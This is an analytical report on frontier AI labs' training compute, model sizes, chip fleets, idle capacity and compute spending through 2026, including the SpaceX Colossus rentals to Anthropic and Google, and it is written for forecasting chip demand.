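On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, a lab would need to add chips faster to keep its training compute growing at the same rate. Labs can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case against long runs.

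### Smaller models after GPT-4

Parameter counts rose steeply until GPT-4. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and unofficial reports put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion. The next flagships were much smaller. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-4's reported size, and the drop is large even if that estimate is off by a factor of two. But GPT-4o probably took somewhat more compute to train than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on benchmark scores.

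Training runs for the best models also grew slowly. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. This is compatible with fivefold growth in the largest runs because the models with the most compute were often not the best ones. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite using more pre-training data than any other model.

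Total parameters can also grow more than training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has nearly 2 trillion parameters, about five times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but only 288 billion are active. While Behemoth was still in training, Epoch AI made a preliminary estimate that its training compute was only 1.4 times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is the hardest case for the middle version of the claim, since OpenAI's capacity was growing rapidly at the time. Epoch AI explains the fall with an illustrative budget. Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reinforcement learning methods, a model with the same $2 million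 of post-training could perform equally well with only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total training cost from $202 million to $22 million.

The tenfold saving comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, and Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 cost closer to $500 million, but the argument depends less on the exact figures. If tripling post-training helps at least as much as tripling pre-training, a lab with this budget can choose between spending an extra $4 million and an extra $400 million for a similar gain.

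OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also takes many experiments and a supply of good training tasks, which people have to design or collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had long expected a model called GPT-5. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

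The saving was likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, $2 million of post-training would grow to $200 million in eight months, and it would no longer be the cheap option.

The cost of serving ChatGPT's enormous user base is a rival explanation. It is a good reason to make GPT-5 small but a weaker reason to use little training compute, because heavy use normally favours training a small model for longer. OpenAI could also have trained a large model and used its output to train a smaller one.

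A data shortage is a less convincing explanation, at least for pre-training. Under the Chinchilla rule, training a dense model with 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 58 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, after allowing for quality and repetition. Not all of that was usable in 2025, but GPT-5 was trained with far less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Data may have held back post-training, where suitable tasks were scarcer.

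Some observers blamed disappointing returns. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been a serious problem for the company. This could well have put OpenAI off building on GPT-4.5, but it doesn't show that scaling had stopped working. A model with three to twenty times GPT-4's compute should have only a moderately lower loss, and GPT-4.5 lacked the reinforcement learning that makes reasoning models good at code. Brockman told Fortune (2025) that "There's no bend in the scaling laws." OpenAI's decision to spend heavily on a larger run the next year is better evidence that it believed this.

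OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. After allowances, the run would tie up around half the fleet for three months. Transformer quotes You's view that this "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. The shortage explains why GPT-5 didn't use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, but not why it used less than a model OpenAI had already trained with a smaller fleet.

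OpenAI may also have had technical trouble with pre-training. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, relays a July 2026 memo in which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said OpenAI had overcome its pre-training problems. SemiAnalysis also believes that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from base models of the GPT-4o era, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If this is true, OpenAI avoided the cost of a new large pre-training run for more than a year. That would fit Epoch AI's account, but the reported pre-training problems make the choice look partly forced.

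Epoch AI's explanation still seems best, because it accounts for both an actual fall in compute and its timing. The chip shortage and any pre-training problems would have made an approach that used less compute more attractive.

### The return to larger models in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first strong sign of a return to larger models. According to leaked information reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on AI forecasting, it belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic did not make it generally available, citing its "large increase in capabilities". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that it took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train, based on how much compute Anthropic had. That would be about seven times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, but the article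 found no reliable figure. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count or training compute.

Mythos Preview's jump in capability is at most weak evidence that it is a larger model. By Anthropic's measurements, it gained about 8 points in two months on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from a pace of about 16 points a year. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later in the smaller tier, was back on the old trend. A larger model would produce this pattern, but so would a better training method not yet used for Opus. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret.

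Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) adds that these were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems and that OpenAI plans to have 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

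Epoch AI's compute estimate is plausible for a cluster like that. These Blackwell GPUs each peak at about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP per second at the precision used for the H100 figures above. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need just under five months to reach the estimate. The tracking page *GPT 6* puts pre-training between about January and July 2026, which is long enough, though those dates are an outsider's estimate as well.

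None of this shows whether GPT-6 Astra has more parameters than GPT-4.5 or even GPT-4. Rumours conflict on whether Astra is Doug, the code name for a much larger OpenAI model that SemiAnalysis described as under way in July. *GPT 6* says it is, but an X user quoted by Wallstreetcn said Doug was a separate, larger project due by November. OpenAI has also not said how it divided Astra's compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, so the largest run ever could have produced a fairly small model.

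SpaceXAI has been more open about its plans. In April 2026 Musk wrote on X that seven models were in training at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. These would be very large even by GPT-4's standard, but they may not be released, and he didn't give their training compute in the post. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models released later in 2026 have no public estimates of training compute based on disclosed parameters, data or hardware. The last Gemini model with a training compute figure in Epoch AI's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024.

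Analysts sometimes estimate a model's size from its price, since a model with more active parameters costs more to serve. If the lab isn't selling at a loss, a low price limits how many active parameters the model can have. A high price is much weaker evidence of size, because it can also reflect faster service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a fast mode that costs twice as much for up to twice the speed.

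The price can also reflect better chips, a higher profit margin or a shortage of capacity. Anthropic charged its partners more for Mythos Preview than for Opus, but it was rationing the model among selected organisations, so the difference is only weak evidence of size. We also can't infer training compute from price, because two models with the same architecture cost the same to serve even if one trained on ten times as much text.

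### The record by generation

The table gives the change at each step. Where an estimate has several possible values, the range reflects the different methods described above.

| Step | Parameters | Training compute | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | ×117 | about ×100 | High: OpenAI published both sizes |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about ×10 | about ×70 | Medium: GPT-4's size and hardware come from leaks |
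| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | about one ninth | about ×1.8 | Low for the amounts, fairly high for the fall in size |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | probably up, amount unknown | ×3 to ×20 | Low: two methods disagree |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | probably down, amount unknown | down, amount unknown | Fairly high for the direction of compute |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | unknown | up, to about 45 times GPT-4 | Fairly high for the direction, low for the amount |
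| Grok-2 to Grok-3 | unknown | about ×15 | Medium: based on known hardware |
| Grok-3 to Grok 4 | unknown | about ×1.1 | Medium |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | unknown | about ×9 | Very low |
| Claude Opus 4 to Mythos Preview | reportedly up | perhaps ×7 | Very low: one researcher's speculation |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro to the 2026 Gemini models | unknown | unknown | No estimate |

The middle version fits the industry over a decade reasonably well, but it fits one lab over a few years less well. OpenAI's largest training runs grew about 4.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only about threefold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.5's training probably began in May 2024 and GPT-6 Astra's about 20 months later, and at that rate capacity would have grown about tenfold in between. Based on the hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5,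 training compute grew between two- and tenfold from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, so it kept pace with capacity only if GPT-4.5's compute was at the very bottom of its estimated range.

OpenAI could probably have trained something larger if it had been willing to use more of its chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, the site could have done a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about two months. The available hardware limits the size of a run, but labs have recently stayed well below that limit, and their runs have grown in uneven jumps. SpaceXAI's training compute rose about 15-fold between Grok-2 and Grok-3, then hardly at all for Grok 4. Forecasters can use the growth of training runs as a rough guide to chip demand over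 five years or more, but they can't reliably predict next year's chip orders from the size of the next model's run.

The strong version of the claim fails as a general rule. OpenAI's new flagship in 2025 was probably smaller than the one before it, even though the company's capacity had grown. OpenAI might have trained a larger model in private, but SemiAnalysis's account of its pre-training troubles makes that less likely. It may still be true that labs eventually use more compute to build larger models, and Mythos Preview and the models Musk described are some evidence for this. But without published parameter counts for the 2026 flagships, this looser version can't support a forecast of chip sales.

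## How much capacity labs have and whether any is idle

A lab's computing capacity is easier to estimate than the size of its models, because chips require buildings, electricity and large payments, some of which companies disclose. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for all five frontier labs. The estimates are good enough to show how fast the labs' chip fleets have grown, but not how many of the chips are in use.

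### From electrical power to H100e

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its electrical capacity over several years. It reported 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into H100e.

OpenAI's gigawatt figures could cover either its computing equipment alone or whole data centres, which also need power for cooling and other building systems. A data centre's total draw is 1.1 to 1.7 times that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI puts 90% probability on the figures covering the equipment alone, partly because the other reading implies a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e.

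The next step is to work out how much power each chip needs. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,275 watts, and other computing equipment adds around 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts. A chip in one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but has 2.53 times the peak speed. One megawatt therefore supports

1,000,000 ÷ 1,450 × 1 ≈ 690 H100e with H100s

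1,000,000 ÷ 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 1,210 H100e with GB200s

OpenAI does not publish its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation. As a rough check, if a third of the 1,300 megawatts OpenAI added in 2025 went to H100s and two thirds to GB200s, it added about 1.35 million H100e. Together with the 386,000 it already had, that makes 1.73 million, very close to Epoch AI's estimate.

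| End of year | Electrical power | Computing power | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 920 |

Electrical power rose 9.5-fold in two years and computing power 17-fold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The same figures imply that the number of physical chips rose only six- or sevenfold, from roughly 180,000 at the end of 2023, many of them older A100s, to a little over 1.1 million at the end of 2025. Growth in H100e is therefore a poor direct predictor of unit sales.

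These growth rates are imprecise because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power could have risen anywhere from about 7.5-fold to 13-fold.

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's fleet from its reported cloud bills and the rental prices of the time. This method gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the power method's estimate, but 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% more than the power method. Capacity would have grown 3.2-fold in 2025 instead of 4.5-fold. At that slower rate, OpenAI's capacity would have grown about sevenfold, instead of tenfold, between the start of training for GPT-4.5 and the start of training for GPT-6 Astra. That narrows the gap between its fleet and its largest training runs but does not clearly close it. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

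### The five labs

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in thousands of H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Lab | December 2024 | December 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276 to 485) | 1,743 (1,251 to 2,185) | ×4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214 to 775) | 1,583 (1,008 to 2,549) | ×3.8 |
| Anthropic | 209 (145 to 298) | 1,190 (842 to 1,717) | ×5.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124 to 480) | 996 (606 to 1,638) | ×4.0 |
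| SpaceXAI | 203 (171 to 237) | 635 (587 to 787) | ×3.1 |

The medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, 4.2 times the total a year earlier. The world had an estimated 12 to 16 million H100e in operation at the time, so the five labs used 38% to 51% of that capacity. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and other uses. Even a complete account of the frontier labs would therefore leave out about half or more of the existing demand for accelerators.

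The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because both labs share their parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, that 69% of this capacity was running, and that DeepMind used 46% of the running capacity. DeepMind's share could easily be a third or two thirds, and Epoch AI says this figure involves a lot of guesswork. For Meta, it assumes that about half of the running capacity went to the AI lab and the rest mostly to choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

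The estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look small, but the figure has some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

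Epoch AI has not published a complete set of estimates for 2026, but several fleets have clearly grown. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e when it rented Colossus 1 in May, and its Indiana site grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Those additions alone would bring Anthropic's total to nearly 1.7 million. SpaceX's two Colossus sites reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, of which perhaps 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI. The newer site alone held about 1.475 million by late November, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Its users include SpaceXAI, Anthropic, the AI start-up Reflection, and Cursor, a coding-tool maker that SpaceX bought this year, but how they divide the capacity is not public.

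OpenAI and Anthropic have probably grown the most. Some forecasters expected each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI takes to mean roughly another fourfold rise in H100 equivalents. If OpenAI filled all of its new capacity with GB200s, it would end the year with 5.5 to 6.7 million H100 equivalents, a little short of fourfold growth.

### Spending and the price of haste

Spending data are more recent. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. It paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

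Chips become around 30% more cost-effective each year, so a lab that triples its spending in a year should get about 3.9 times as much computing power. That is consistent with OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupling. But this estimate holds only if the lab keeps buying on similar terms, which Anthropic did not do.

Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator in November, ahead of selling shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company, which mainly blamed its third-quarter loss on the $5.0 billion it had spent on short-term contracts for computing capacity. This capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. This confirms the reports that Anthropic paid a premium for speed, and shows that it did so on about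 half of its compute spending that quarter.

The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the premium. If short-term compute cost twice the usual price, for example, Anthropic's nearly $10 billion bought only as much as $7.5 billion would have under long-term contracts. A forecaster who assumed long-term prices for the whole sum would then overestimate Anthropic's added capacity by a third.

The premium is strong evidence that Anthropic was short of chips, since the company accepted higher prices and a quarterly loss to get them.

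### Four kinds of idle capacity

Epoch AI's estimates measure how many chips a lab has available, although Epoch describes them as the compute that labs use. Epoch does not model utilisation and notes that a lab may sometimes leave rented chips idle. Whether labs use all the chips they have depends on what counts as idle.

| Kind of idle capacity | Usual causes | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
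| Sold but not installed | Shipping, server assembly, installation | Chip sales compared with capacity in working data centres |
| Installed without power | Late grid connections or generators | Operators' statements, or available power compared with chips on site |
| Powered but unassigned | Weak demand, unsuitable hardware, too few staff | Internal job records, capacity offered for rent, falling rental prices |
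| Assigned but below peak speed | Waiting for data or slower chips, failed jobs | The FLOP in a known run compared with the chips and time it took |

The largest visible gap between compute sold and compute in use comes from chips that haven't been installed yet. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The remaining 4 to 8 million is similar in size to the combined fleets of the five frontier labs.

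That sounds like a glut, but rapid growth would produce a gap of this size even if every buyer installed its chips promptly. If the total stock triples each year, the share that is running after a delay of L years is

3^(−L)

This gives 76% for a delay of one quarter and 58% for two. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a two-quarter delay would leave 71% running. Having many uninstalled chips is therefore normal in a boom, and only a lengthening delay would suggest that buyers can't absorb what they have bought.

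There is little evidence on how long chips take to enter use after delivery. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that delivered hardware took about three months to start earning money, and later that year said it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. Epoch AI argues that a lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce chip sales, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. But customers may do so for a while to secure their place in the queue, and during that time sales overstate what data centres can use.

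Missing power has a similar effect. The chips "sitting in inventory" that Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned about may be in a warehouse instead of a server rack, but either way they can't run without electricity. His remark shows that this can happen at one of the largest buyers, though he gave no number of chips in it. S&P Global (2026) found that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon around the turn of the year, so the remark doesn't suggest weak demand. When power arrives, a company with chips in storage can expand for a time without buying more.

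Powered but idle chips are the direct test of the weak version of the claim, but they are also the hardest to see from outside. A lab can be short of chips in the morning and have spare ones at night. Early in 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time count more towards their limits. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, explains that the aim was to shift work to hours when Anthropic had more capacity. A lab can fill quiet hours with experiments, data generation or training, but outsiders can't check how much of the spare capacity it uses. A lab could therefore be rationing its customers while its average utilisation is well below 100%.

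Chips assigned to a job can still run below peak speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, a run that would take about 28 days at peak speed and 80 days at 35% utilisation. Better software can recover some of the lost speed. Raising utilisation from 30% to 40% adds as much useful computing as buying a third more chips, so a forecast that leaves out such gains will overestimate chip sales.

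### Who wanted Colossus 1

SpaceX's rental of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is the best test so far of whether labs leave working chips unassigned. The site was complete and powered, with about 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 276,000 H100s (276,000 H100e). SpaceX's own frontier lab, SpaceXAI, was already training larger models. If labs always put spare capacity into a larger model, SpaceXAI would have kept the site.

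Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's share prospectus. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The deal also covers an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports an initial commitment of six months. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's total cloud bill for 2025.

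Musk had attributed the deal to the move to Colossus 2, but Bloomberg later reported that the reason was technical problems connecting Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026) gives more detail from the same report. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models across three sites, but the other two were more than 10 miles from Colossus 1, and delays on an ageing network slowed the whole cluster. The mix of chip generations made this worse, because chips that work in step have to wait for the slowest. SpaceX decided it would gain more from renting out the site than from fixing it.

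The mix of chips can't have been the main problem. If every chip in Colossus 1 had run at the speed of a Hopper, the site would have delivered the equivalent of 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17%. The site also had some older accelerators, but SpaceX could have left those out of a large run. The network problem is a better explanation, but it only prevented SpaceX from using Colossus 1 as part of a larger cluster.

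Colossus 1 alone could still have trained a very large model. At 30% utilisation, it could have matched the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 in about 10 weeks. SpaceXAI had better hardware for its next model and apparently didn't think a second run of that size was worth the rent it would lose.

SpaceXAI may also have lacked the people to use more chips. According to 虎嗅网, its pre-training team had shrunk from more than 20 people to fewer than five by mid-May. Extra chips are of little use to a team that can't design and supervise more experiments, and forecasts based only on hardware leave out this limit.

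SpaceXAI still had plenty of compute, however. The second phase of Colossus 2 came online by April 2026 and added about 278,000 H100e, almost exactly what SpaceX rented out at Colossus 1 the following month. The prospectus says SpaceXAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so the rental doesn't show that the lab had lost interest in larger models. But SpaceXAI didn't put every available chip into a larger training run, which counts against the strong claim that labs turn all new compute into larger models.

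It isn't clear how idle Colossus 1 was before the deal. 凤凰网科技 describes it as underused and 虎嗅网 says the move to Colossus 2 left a lot of capacity idle, but neither gives a utilisation rate. The chips could have been almost entirely unassigned, or busy with work that SpaceXAI considered unimportant. The length of the idle period is also unknown, and a few weeks between tenants would be much weaker evidence of spare capacity than half a year.

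Anthropic, by contrast, used the whole site to serve its customers. The hardware had been awkward for another company's training, but it was good enough for this because a data centre can answer users' questions without a fast connection to other sites.

Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 until June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Udinmwen also reports that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine and told engineers they could be fired for "wasting GPUs". The warning suggests that SpaceX was still using some of its own chips poorly even as it rented out others.

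### What prices and usage limits add

The Google deal makes it possible to put a price on an idle chip. If the GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e. With 730 hours in a month, Google pays

$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730) ≈ $4.50 per H100e per hour

At that price, leaving 100,000 H100e unused for one day loses the owner about $11 million in rent. Repeating Grok 4's training at Colossus 1 would have forgone more than $2 billion in rent.

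Google is paying far above earlier prices. On one-year contracts, an H100 cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, three-year contracts were available at $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. Adding the 30% rise that Epoch AI reports for 2026 gives about $1.70 to $2.10, still less than half of what Google is paying. The comparison isn't exact, because Google's fee covers related computing resources as well as the GPUs, and customers pay extra for a very large block of chips at short notice. 卜's *SpaceX"出租算力之谜"有了解释* also mentions critics who think the SpaceX deals were priced above the market and may involve circular financing, in which companies invest in their own customers or suppliers. The general rise in prices is therefore better evidence of a shortage than this one contract.

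A rise in H100 rental prices is fairly strong evidence against large numbers of idle chips, because older chips normally get cheaper. Each new generation does more work per dollar and per watt, so an H100 should lose rental value every year. If its price rises instead, customers must be willing to pay more for hardware they know is outdated. That would be hard to explain if many powered chips were unassigned, since their owners could have earned money by renting them out at slightly lower prices.

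Usage limits are harder to interpret. In *The great compute crunch* (2026), Kim describes heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and planned their working days around the resets. But a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another prompt, so the provider has to set some limit even when it has plenty of chips. Changes in the limits are more informative, since Anthropic tightened them at peak hours when it was short of capacity and relaxed them on the day it announced the Colossus deal.

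Dropped products and internal disputes over chips, such as those Greg Brockman described at OpenAI, show that chips have competing uses, but not that labs would buy more regardless of price. A lab can drop an image generator because the product loses money, and teams would compete for chips even at a company with a generous budget.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This is some evidence against a capacity shortage, because a company that can't serve all its customers would normally raise prices. But the cuts may mean that newer models are cheaper to run, or that Anthropic feared losing customers to rivals more than running out of capacity. Either way, a lab that is short of chips may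 not be able to charge whatever it likes for using them.

The market evidence supports the weak version of the claim for 2026, at least across the labs as a group. Some chips were probably unassigned at any given moment, but a company with a large block of them could rent them out quickly.

### How a shortage could become a surplus

A shortage means that demand exceeds supply at today's prices. Chips that a lab orders now will come online later, after supply and demand have both changed, so today's shortage is weak evidence about whether the lab will need them.

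According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100 equivalents. That quarter's shipments exceed OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. With a delay of one to two quarters between shipment and use, most of those chips will start running between late 2026 and spring 2027, regardless of demand in the meantime.

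Demand is hard to predict that far ahead. Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, says in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO reveals the compute gamble that could sink any AI company* (2026) that small changes in monthly or weekly growth compound into very different outcomes. Suppose a lab expects its need for compute to grow by 10% a month and orders chips 18 months in advance, enough for a 5.6-fold increase. If growth is 7% a month, the lab will need only 3.4 times its original compute, and 39% of its fleet will be idle. If growth is 13%, it will need nine times its original compute and can meet only 62% of demand.

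Errors of this size are realistic because growth can slow sharply within months. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. If the second-quarter rate had continued, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion instead of $17 billion. It would have been unreasonable to plan on that rate continuing, and Anthropic was still short of capacity.

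So far, labs' mistakes have mostly been to order too little compute. In April 2026, Kim reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year to train and run their models. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion of that, leaving roughly $15 billion for Anthropic, which had spent about $19 billion by the end of September. A lab that has just run short has good reason to order extra next time, and if its rivals do the same, the industry can end up with too much.

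Customers can also leave faster than labs can cut their costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts the company's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Some customers may want to leave. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. In June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in the following quarter, so the complaints had not yet caused total demand to fall.

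Some of the demand behind the present shortage is also meant to be temporary. Anthropic told investors that it plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. The owners of the chips it now rents will then have to find other users. Anthropic can leave Colossus 1 on three months' notice, and SpaceX would then have to find a new tenant or go back to running older, mixed hardware that it didn't want for its own training. A forecaster who counts both Anthropic's current rentals and the capacity it has ordered to replace them will count the same demand twice.

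## What labs use added compute for

At any given time, a frontier lab uses most of its chips to run models for customers, generate training data and run experiments, rather than to train its next model. A forecast of chip demand has to cover all of this work. Labs rarely publish how they divide their chips among these uses, so outsiders estimate it from what the labs spend.

### Reading the split from spending reports

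In September 2024, OpenAI told investors it would spend $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research that year, according to documents journalists later saw. The research figure understates actual spending because OpenAI spread that cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. That gives about $5 billion for R&D and a little under $2 billion for inference. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, the R&D total would be about $6 billion.

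These figures include a projection for the last quarter of 2024, but they are consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion, since inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about half. They exclude what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. The chips Microsoft used for this were part of the demand created by OpenAI's models, even though OpenAI didn't pay for them.

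Epoch AI based its estimates for Anthropic on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. It counted the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as spending on inference. That may be slightly too high, because direct costs can include things like customer support. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their figures are more reliable.

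| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | about $7 billion | about 55% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

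In the 2025 row, OpenAI's inference spending is its total cloud bill of $16.3 billion minus its projected R&D spending. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's description of a roughly even split between the two that year. By this estimate, OpenAI's inference spending about quadrupled in a year, while its R&D spending less than doubled. Z.ai is at the other extreme because it had few paying customers and earned only $27 million in the period.

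Audited accounts may show whom a lab paid but not how it used the chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI paid Microsoft nearly $17 billion, close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025. That is close to the estimated cloud bill, though some of the money may have been for things other than compute.

The compute totals reported from Anthropic's share prospectus also combine R&D and inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, which is already more than the $6.8 billion in the table for all of 2025. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion.

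In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the most specific estimate for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel (2026). He says that a lab typically uses about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for inference. This matches the 60:40 split for Anthropic in 2025 but only weakly confirms it, because he may have relied on some of the same reports.

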